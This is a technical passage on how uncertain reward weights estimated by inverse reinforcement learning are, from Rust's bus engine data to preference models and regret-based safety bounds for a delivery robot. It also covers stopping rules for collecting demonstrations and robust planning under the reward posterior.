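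| Discount factor | R | c | Rise in monthly cost per 5,000 miles | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 10.14 | 2.26 | $1.68 | 0 |
| 0.975 | 9.05 | 3.78 | $3.13 | −0.31 |
| 0 | 7.64 | 71.5 | $70 | −1.87 |

The dollar figures use Rust's method, which sets R equal to $7,513, the actual cost of a replacement for these buses. Lowering the discount factor from 0.9999 to 0.975 nearly doubles the operating cost but barely affects the fit. The change in c is more than twice its published standard error, so that standard error omits an important part of the uncertainty.

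Even the short-sighted model is hard to reject with group 4 alone (p = 0.053), although the evidence against it is strong when Rust pools all four groups. Rust's main table gives p = 0.0035 for the pooled data, but this looks like a misprint, since the test statistic of 12.8 with one degree of freedom corresponds to 0.00035. Rust also objects that a discount factor of zero makes operating costs rise implausibly fast. The replication *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* corrected discrepancies in data processing between the original and later archives, which changed the estimates modestly and the p-values hardly at all.

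#### What the mileage weight measures

Mileage may also be a proxy for age. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.955 between mileage and time since the last replacement in Rust's data, and uses time in place of mileage. If a reward included both, that correlation alone would imply a variance inflation factor of about 11. The standard error of c does not reflect this ambiguity, because Rust's model assumes that age has no effect.

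Some later uses of the estimates do not depend on these diagnostics. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) uses 10.08 and 2.293 as exact costs in a test problem for learning algorithms. The test problem needs only a definite reward, and the paper does not claim that the resulting optimal policy describes Zurcher's behavior.

### Checks before fitting

The EconIRL documentation lists checks to run before fitting a model like Rust's. Analysts should confirm that the feature matrix has full rank, look at its condition number, and check that the data cover most states and include enough examples of each action. They also need to fix the level and scale of the reward, and to check that each row of transition probabilities adds up to one and that the array isn't transposed, since a transposed array can look plausible and still give the wrong costs.

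For the bus data, the most important check is whether each action appears often enough. Two features with full rank would pass the rank test, but the documentation warns that when the data contain almost no replacements, a model can fit well and still leave the replacement cost weakly identified. It does not specify how many replacements are enough. Its worked example has 7,500 observations, covers 186 of 200 states and has a rank of 3 out of 3, but gives neither the condition number nor the share of each action.

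The package's guidance on condition numbers is also loose. For one estimator, EconIRL warns of slow convergence above about 100, which concerns computation rather than the precision of the weights. For another, it marks 20.4 as a pass. A simulated version of the bus problem in EconIRL's *Bus engine replacement* has a condition number of 11.1. None of these numbers could replace a standard error, and the documentation says that satisfactory checks do not prove the model.

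It also matters which bus data a user has. EconIRL's *Bus Engine Example* reports a replacement cost of 3.07 with a standard error of only 0.07. The long-run replacement rate in that fit is 5.3% a month, far above the rate in Rust's four groups, so the estimate is not a replication of Rust's 10.08.

### Driving routes

In their machine-learning study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, Ziebart and colleagues judged the model by how well it predicted routes. Their method gave no uncertainty for the weights, and outsiders cannot calculate the correlations between the weight estimates because the original trajectories are not public.

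The individual weights in the Google Maps application are even harder to interpret. According to Rawat and Rust, its reward has 360 million parameters and improved route quality by 16–24%. This improvement is strong evidence that the reward is useful for recommending routes, but little evidence of how much travellers care about, say, hills compared with traffic, since many different sets of parameters could produce similar recommendations.

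*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* notes that flexible methods generally lack guarantees for confidence intervals. Classical models like Rust's provide intervals, but these can be wrong if the assumed form of the reward is wrong.

### Preferences between chatbot answers

A much fuller report of uncertainty comes from a study of people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, wanted to know whether people reward answers that agree with them. They took 15,000 comparisons from a data set used to train chatbots and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. Their model is

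P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·φ))

where each entry of φ is −1, 0 or +1. This is the softmax likelihood for a single choice between two actions, so the coefficients are reward weights.

Sharma and colleagues drew 6,000 posterior samples from four chains and plotted a median with 50% and 95% credible intervals for each feature. Other things being equal, the presence of one feature in an answer changed the probability that people preferred it by up to about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features.

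Sharma and colleagues also looked at the posterior correlations. The strongest, −0.3, was between the weights for matching views the user had stated and matching views the user had only implied. They judged that the separate effects might be unreliable and reported the combined effect instead. This was cautious, since a correlation of −0.3 between two weights, considered on their own, inflates each variance by only 10%. Reporting the combined effect was also the right kind of response to a ridge, because the data determine the combination better than its parts.

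Pairwise correlations can still be low when many features share several weak directions. Credible intervals help because a poorly identified weight should have a wide one, but here the prior limits their width. Sharma and colleagues used a Laplace prior with a scale of 0.01, chosen with held-out data. Under this prior alone, the 95% interval for a weight is ±0.03, or 49.3% to 50.7% as a probability of preference. A narrow interval around 50% could therefore mean that people do not care about a feature or that the comparisons contain almost no evidence about it. Plotting the prior interval alongside the posterior intervals would help readers distinguish these cases.

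### What field data can test

Accuracy on held-out behaviour is a fair test of prediction, but it does not confirm a model's individual weights. The 23-feature model of Sharma and colleagues predicted 71.3% of held-out preferences, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data, so its features capture much of what a far larger model can predict. But shifting weight from one correlated feature to another would lower the 23-feature model's accuracy only slightly.

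This test can be very weak, as it is with the bus data. Discount factors of 0.9999 and 0.975 differ by 0.31 in log-likelihood over 4,329 bus-months. At that rate, a difference of 2 would require about 28,000 bus-months, or some 60 years of records for the 37 buses in group 4. A change in the price of engines would be more informative. Rust's forward-looking and short-sighted models predict the same demand for engines at the actual price, but the short-sighted model predicts more replacements at lower prices and fewer at higher ones. Prices had hardly changed, so the two models could not be distinguished from the records.

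Prediction can still distinguish between models of behaviour that differ enough. In the Google Maps data, a model in which travellers plan ten steps ahead predicted routes better than models with no planning or unlimited planning. The EconIRL package reproduces this pattern with simulated travellers, but it holds the reward fixed while varying the planning horizon. The simulation therefore does not show whether changing the weights could compensate for the wrong horizon, as changing R can for the wrong discount factor.

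Rust also asked the decision-maker himself, which few analysts do. Several cost functions fitted almost equally well but implied very different behaviour above 300,000 miles, where there were few observations. Rust asked Zurcher which curve looked most like his own decisions, and Zurcher chose the ones in which the monthly chance of replacement levels off at 7% or 8%. An interview cannot prove that a reward is correct, but it can add information about situations where there are few observed choices.

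The other test available in the field is to fit the weights separately to different subsamples. Rust found a highly significant difference between groups 1–3 and group 4, with a test statistic of 85.5, and concluded that the two costs differed between the groups. Most of that statistic comes from differences in the buses' monthly mileage, which the test also covered. The likelihood of the replacement decisions alone gives a statistic of 8.6 with two degrees of freedom (p = 0.014). This is still evidence of a difference, although R differs between the groups by only 0.5 standard errors and c by 1.3. When two estimates are strongly correlated, a combination of them can differ clearly even if neither does on its own.

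Preference data raise a similar problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the data set that Sharma and colleagues used, along with two others. People preferred the more validating answer somewhat more often on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied between data sets. The effect was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A single weight on agreement therefore averages over situations in which people want different things, and it may not fit each situation even when its credible interval is narrow.

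Instability can thus come from noise along a ridge, from real differences between people or situations, or from a wrong model. To tell noise from the other two, an analyst can compare the difference d between two subsamples' estimates with its expected size:

dᵀ (Σ₁ + Σ₂)⁻¹ d

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the two posterior covariance matrices under flat priors. If the true weights are the same, this quantity approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per weight. Readers can run the comparison on published estimates only if the analyst reports the correlations as well as the standard errors.

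## Safety bounds computed from the reward posterior

An engineer about to deploy the delivery robot may care less about the drivers' exact priorities than about how badly the robot could behave if it has estimated them wrongly. One measure of this is regret, the reward lost by following the chosen policy instead of the best one under the true weights. Because the true weights are uncertain, regret also has a posterior distribution, and a high quantile of it can serve as a safety bound. Whether a ridge in the reward posterior makes this bound large depends on how the available policies differ.

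### How a ridge enters a bound

Let Δμ be the difference between the feature expectations of two policies. The first policy then earns w·Δμ more reward than the second. Under the normal approximation, this difference has mean ŵ·Δμ and variance

ΔμᵀΣΔμ = (v₁·Δμ)²/λ₁ + (v₂·Δμ)²/λ₂ + …

where Σ is the posterior covariance matrix of the weights, and vₖ and λₖ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the posterior precision matrix. A weak direction has a small λₖ, but it adds to the variance only if the two policies differ in that direction.

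Suppose the robot faces two choices after its 50 demonstrations. In the first, a careful route has one unit more of both clearance and slowness than a hurried route, so Δμ = (1, 1). In the second, a detour has one unit of clearance and a crawl past people has one unit of slowness, so Δμ = (1, −1). The fitted weights of 0.9 and 0.3 favour the careful route and the detour. If the reward difference has mean m and standard deviation s, the 95% value-at-risk of the regret is 1.645s − m, or zero if that is negative.

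| | Careful or hurried | Detour or crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Expected advantage of the preferred policy | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.14 | 1.41 |
| Probability that the preferred policy is worse | practically 0 | 0.34 |
| 95% value-at-risk of the regret | 0 | 1.73 |
| The same, ignoring the posterior correlation | 0.45 | 1.05 |

For the detour, the bound is nearly three times the expected advantage. The average regret is much smaller, at 0.31.

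The last row shows the bounds a reader would calculate from the two standard errors alone. Ignoring the correlation makes the careful route look risky when it is safe, and understates the possible loss from the detour by about 40%. Using only the diagonal of the information matrix is even worse, since it gives a bound of zero for both choices.

### Sampling the regret

With many policies to compare, the best alternative changes with the weights, and the formula for two policies no longer applies. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore estimate the distribution of the regret by sampling. They draw N reward functions from the posterior with a version of Ramachandran and Amir's method. For each sampled reward Rᵢ, they find the best policy, evaluate the policy π that the robot would actually use, and record the difference:

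Zᵢ = (best achievable return under Rᵢ) − (return of π under Rᵢ)

They then sort these values from smallest to largest. The value at position αN would be a point estimate of the α-quantile, but with a finite sample it could be too low. To get a bound that holds with confidence 1 − δ, they take the value at a slightly higher position:

k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉

where z is the (1 − δ) quantile of the standard normal distribution. Their grid-world runs take 10,000 sampling steps, discard the first 100 and keep every 20th, which leaves 495 samples. For a 95% confidence bound on the 95% quantile, k is then 478, compared with 471 for the point estimate.

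The quantile level α covers uncertainty about the reward, given the prior and the model of the demonstrator, while the confidence level 1 − δ covers only the error from drawing a finite number of samples, which the formula treats as independent. It takes at least 59 independent samples for the largest one to be a 95% confidence bound on the 95% quantile. On the robot's ridge, 10,000 draws from a random walk with steps of 0.1 are equivalent to only about 25 independent samples.

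Brown and Niekum also fix the scale of the reward by making the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. Without a rule like this, multiplying the weights by a constant would multiply the regret by the same constant. But the rule can shorten a ridge in the posterior. Nearly all the weight vectors that satisfy it and fit the robot's demonstrations have no negative weights, whereas 44% of the original posterior probability is on vectors with a negative weight. With β still at 1, the bound for the detour falls from 1.73 to about 0.9. About a third of that reduction comes from the smaller scale. The rest comes from cutting off the ends of the ridge, so the scaling rule works like an informative prior.

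#### The experiments

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random grid worlds, each with 81 squares and eight types of terrain. The robot moved in the intended direction 70% of the time and otherwise slipped to one side. In one test, they applied the bound to a policy from Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm. The 95% quantile bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it was at least as large as the true regret in 98% of cases.

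An older guarantee by Syed and Schapire bounded regret at 143 after one demonstration and 48 after nine. Regret in this task cannot exceed 10, so both bounds were uninformative. The guarantee would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. But it requires no prior over rewards, while Brown and Niekum drew the true weights at random and used a uniform prior. When the prior and likelihood match the simulation, a posterior quantile should have roughly the right coverage on average, so the 98% result mainly confirms that the method works as intended. The experiment did not vary the correlation between features.

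A second test used demonstrations in which 20% of the actions were random. The bounds remained accurate for values of the rationality parameter β above 1 and up to 10, but were often too low at β = 50. Earlier studies had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations. Setting β too high can make the posterior too narrow around weights that partly fit the noise.

In a driving simulation, Brown and Niekum used one 100-step demonstration in which the driver avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. They compared their bound with a worst-case bound, which assumes the most damaging possible reward even if it explains the demonstration poorly.

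| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 95% quantile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last. It equals the largest gap between the policy and the demonstration on any single feature, and the safe policy spends far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did. But the posterior gives little probability to rewards that weight the lane so heavily, because the demonstrator kept changing lanes. The worst-case bound also does not distinguish a strong direction from a weak one. In the robot example, if the two policies in each choice were the demonstrator's and the robot's, the bound would be 1 in both cases.

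### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the bound into a stopping rule. They divide the regret under each sampled reward by the gap between the best policy and a random one:

normalised regret = (best return − robot's return) / (best return − random policy's return)

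The ratio is 0 for the best policy and 1 for a policy no better than random. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when a 95% confidence bound on a chosen quantile of the ratio falls below a threshold, such as 0.3.

For the robot's choice between the detour and the crawl, a random policy takes each route half the time. The normalised regret is then 2 if the detour is the wrong choice and 0 if it is the right one, whatever the size of the loss. With a 95% quantile, the robot can stop collecting demonstrations only when the probability of a wrong choice is below 5%. If the fitted weights stayed at 0.9 and 0.3, this would take about 750 demonstrations of the usual kind. For the choice between the careful and the hurried route, the same formula gives two demonstrations, although the normal approximation is unreliable with so few. The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends on the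 choices the robot will face.

Trinh and colleagues also propose a rule based on percentage improvement over an existing policy. The rule divides by the existing policy's return, so a better policy appears worse when that return is negative. If the robot's existing policy is to crawl, its return is negative with posterior probability 34%.

#### Simulations and the user study

In simulation, Trinh and colleagues compared their rule with two alternatives, one that stops when the learned policy has not changed for several demonstrations and one that stops when the policy reproduces a set of held-out demonstrations. They scored each rule with F1, which penalises stopping too early and failing to stop once the policy is good enough. In a grid world and a driving task, their rule scored close to 1 at every threshold and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. Across all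 the tasks, its F1 scores did not differ significantly from those of the held-out rule.

Stopping once the policy settled took somewhat fewer demonstrations in these two tasks but was much less accurate. Trinh and colleagues point out that a policy may stop changing only because successive demonstrations convey much the same information. The delivery robot's drivers provide such demonstrations, since nearly all their routes vary along the careful–hurried direction.

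Accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. However, the robot wrongly declared that it had seen enough in more than 5% of cases once around 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. False declarations matter more for safety, so 20% is the more relevant limit.

In the user study, 11 participants taught a simulated robot in the grid world and the driving task under each of the three stopping rules, without knowing which rule was in use. Some received a randomly generated reward to teach and others designed their own.

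| | Regret bound | Policy stops changing | Held-out demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world: states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid world: rating out of 5 | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: rating out of 5 | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant in both tasks, but the differences in ratings were not. On average, 14% of the demonstrations in the grid world and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. The regret rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in simulation. Trinh and colleagues suggest this is because people choose more informative examples than a random generator does. The study suggests that the rule saves users effort, but ratings of how well a policy matches the user's intentions are weaker evidence than measured regret, and they don't show how the policy would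 perform in a different environment.

### The same posterior in a new environment

A regret bound of zero in one building does not guarantee a bound of zero in the next. In the corridor from the earlier example, crawling is almost certainly the best of the three options under the posterior from the 50 demonstrations, so the 95% bound on its regret is zero. At the junction with the side door, the detour has feature expectations of (2, 0) and waiting beside people has (0, 2). The fitted weights favour the detour, but the 95% bound on its regret is 3.45.

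The posterior is the same in the corridor and at the junction, but the reward difference between the corridor options depends almost entirely on the sum of the weights, which is well determined. At the junction, the difference between taking the detour and waiting depends only on the weakly identified direction. A robot could therefore pass every test in corridors and still fail at a junction.

Averaging can hide the problem even if the test includes the junction. If one trip in 50 involves the junction and the rest have zero regret, the bound on the average regret is only 0.07. Trinh and colleagues' robot can instead compute a bound for each starting state and request a demonstration where the bound is highest. In their simulations, this reduced the number of states that needed a demonstration by about 13%.

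#### Choosing environments that shrink the bound

Villin and colleagues derive a bound that takes account of the change of environment explicitly. They collect demonstrations in several environments that share one reward. Let H_k be the sum of the information matrices from the first k demonstrations, w_k the estimated weights and w\* the true ones. With high probability, w\* lies in an ellipsoid around the estimate:

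(w_k − w\*)ᵀ H_k (w_k − w\*) ≤ C_k

where C_k grows only logarithmically with k. The inequality extends a result that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved for a single environment.

Now take a possible new environment P, in which one demonstration would add the information matrix H_P. Villin and colleagues define its information gain as the largest value of

(vᵀ H_P v) / (vᵀ H_k v)

over all identifiable directions v, and write it g_k(P). They prove that the regret in the new environment is at most g_k(P) × C_k. Near the true weights, regret is roughly half the squared error in the weights, with each direction weighted by how strongly it affects behaviour in P. The information matrix H_P measures this sensitivity. The environment where a weight error would do the most damage is therefore also the one where a demonstration would reveal the most.

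In the robot's original building, a new demonstration has an information gain of 1/50 = 0.02. Suppose that in another building, slower routes pass closer to people, so that the correlation between clearance and slowness is −0.98. The information gain there is 1.98, 99 times as large, and the bound on the regret grows by the same factor.

The numerical value of the bound is less useful. For two weights, 50 demonstrations, deterministic outcomes and 95% confidence, the formula gives a C_k of about 700, compared with 5.99 under the normal approximation. The theorem also requires a minimum amount of information in the least informed direction, and the robot's demonstrations fall far short of it. Environments can still be compared, because the comparison uses only the information gains, which do not depend on C_k.

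Villin and colleagues' algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the weights, then repeatedly requests a demonstration in the environment with the largest estimated gain. After the first phase, the guaranteed regret falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments are available. An environment outside this set can have additional regret from directions that none of the available environments identify. For example, if none of them has a ramp, more demonstrations in them will not help the robot decide whether to use one.

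In the experiment with 100 mazes, active selection reached the same worst-case regret with 20 demonstrations as simple cycling did with 100. This result came from a version that skipped the first phase, so the theorem does not cover it. The version with both phases caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The benefit of active selection depends on how much the environments differ. In the random decision problems with 20 states, it gave no advantage when all environments revealed the same information. When the environments differed by varying amounts, its worst-case regret over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.13 after 100 demonstrations, compared with 0.20 for cycling and 0.24 for a single environment. When the environments were uniformly diverse, active selection did only slightly better than cycling.

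### Planning with the whole posterior

If no informative demonstrations are available, the robot can still choose a policy that performs tolerably under most of the plausible weights. Doing so requires an objective other than expected reward, which depends on the posterior only through its mean.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses a reward written by an engineer, instead of demonstrations, as evidence about what the engineer wants. It assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the environments the engineer had in mind. Any other reward that would produce similar behaviour there is then about equally plausible. In one test, two sensors agree about the terrain during training, so nothing determines how the reward should be divided between them. At test time, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot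 that directly optimises the written reward may drive into the lava. The paper's planner maximises reward under the worst of a set of posterior samples, and it heads for a target on which both sensors agree.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that plans for the worst case would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. The robot's choice also depends on where each feature's zero is set. Between the crawl and the detour, it will choose whichever counts as zero on both features unless the other is better under every sample. Since the zero point is usually arbitrary, the planner has to measure rewards against a meaningful reference, such as the average features seen in training.

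A less extreme method comes from Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. They choose the policy that maximises

λ × (expected reward) + (1 − λ) × (average reward in the worst cases)

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and the worst cases might be the worst 5% of the posterior. The second average is called the conditional value-at-risk. Ordinary value-at-risk is computationally hard to optimise and ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are. With conditional value-at-risk, a planner can solve the problem efficiently as a linear program when there are finitely many states and actions and the dynamics are known. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous problems with unknown dynamics.

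In the earlier example, the robot chooses between the detour and the gentler route, which has half a unit of each feature. Averaged over the worst 5% of the posterior, the detour's reward is −0.57 and the gentler route's is 0.45. Their expected rewards are 0.90 and 0.60, so the robot takes the detour only if λ is above about 0.77.

A less obvious drawback of this objective is that a robot that tosses a coin between the detour and the crawl gets the same score as one that takes the gentler route, because the feature expectations are the same. Yet on every trip the coin-tossing robot takes either the detour or the crawl, and one of them may be badly wrong. The method does recommend randomising in practice. In a machine-maintenance example, the most cautious policy replaces parts with some probability in two of the four stages of wear, and always in the last.

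Which policy is cautious also depends on the baseline used to measure performance. Brown and colleagues give the robot one demonstration that stays on white squares and avoids red ones, which leaves the penalty for red uncertain. The optimal policy for the mean reward takes a shortcut through red. Planning only for worst-case regret relative to the demonstrator produces a policy that avoids red completely. Planning only for worst-case reward produces one that still crosses one red square, because white squares may carry a penalty too and the shortcut reduces the time spent on them.

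*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar example with a tile of unknown reward. Crossing it has a value of 8.0 under the mean reward, compared with 5.2 for going around. After the planner subtracts two posterior standard deviations, the value of crossing drops to 2.7 and the robot goes around.

A more cautious plan can also be more efficient. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) studies robots that infer the objectives of other moving agents. Planning with the full posterior kept the agents further apart than planning with the single most probable estimate. This sometimes raised the robot's costs slightly, but it lowered them in an intersection scenario where overconfident plans led both agents to enter at once and then brake.

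### What invalidates a bound

All these methods depend on the posterior being right, and a bound can be far too low without any visible sign of error. The table gives the 95% bound an analyst would report after each of four mistakes, for the robot's choice between the detour and the crawl.

| Mistake | Reported bound |
|---|---|
| None | 1.73 |
| The sampler covers only 40% of the ridge's true spread | 0.33 |
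| The prior on each weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, without good reason | 0.62 |
| The simulator understates clearance by 0.014 standard deviations | 1.03 |
| The reward omits a feature that was constant in the demonstrations | 1.73 |

An analyst can find the first two mistakes most easily, by running the sampler from distant starting points and recomputing the bound under several priors. For a safety decision, the analyst should report the highest bound among the priors a reasonable person might hold.

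Errors in the model of the demonstrator or the world get more dangerous as the data accumulate. Suppose the drivers' true weights are 0.5 for clearance and 0.7 for slowness, so the detour is worse than the crawl by 0.2. With the same simulator error and 5,000 demonstrations, the estimates would centre on about 0.85 and 0.35, and the posterior would be narrow enough to give a bound of zero for the detour. Villin and colleagues prove that a mistaken model of the demonstrator adds a term to the regret bound that more demonstrations cannot remove. If the rationality parameter is wrong, this term grows with the square of the relative error. Recomputing the bound with several simulators and several models of behaviour gives some idea of how much these errors affect it.

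A missing feature is harder to detect, because the posterior cannot include uncertainty about a weight that the model does not have. Suppose the detour passes a ward where patients sleep, and all the demonstrations took place elsewhere. If disturbing the patients reduces the reward by 3 units and the fitted weights are otherwise right, the regret of the detour is 2.4, well above the reported 1.73. A larger penalty could make the regret arbitrarily high. If the drivers did sometimes pass the ward in the demonstrations, their reluctance to do so would change the fitted weights of whichever recorded features correlate with it, and the estimates for clearance and slowness would be wrong as well.

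Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a planner can sometimes avoid a hazard for which the engineer never defined a feature. In their harder tests, the robot received 50 raw sensor readings, and lava produced an unfamiliar pattern in them. Many rewards that fitted the training environment penalised that pattern, so the cautious planner avoided the lava. This works only if the sensors respond to the hazard. If no measurement distinguishes the ward from any other hallway, someone who knows the building has to give the robot that information.
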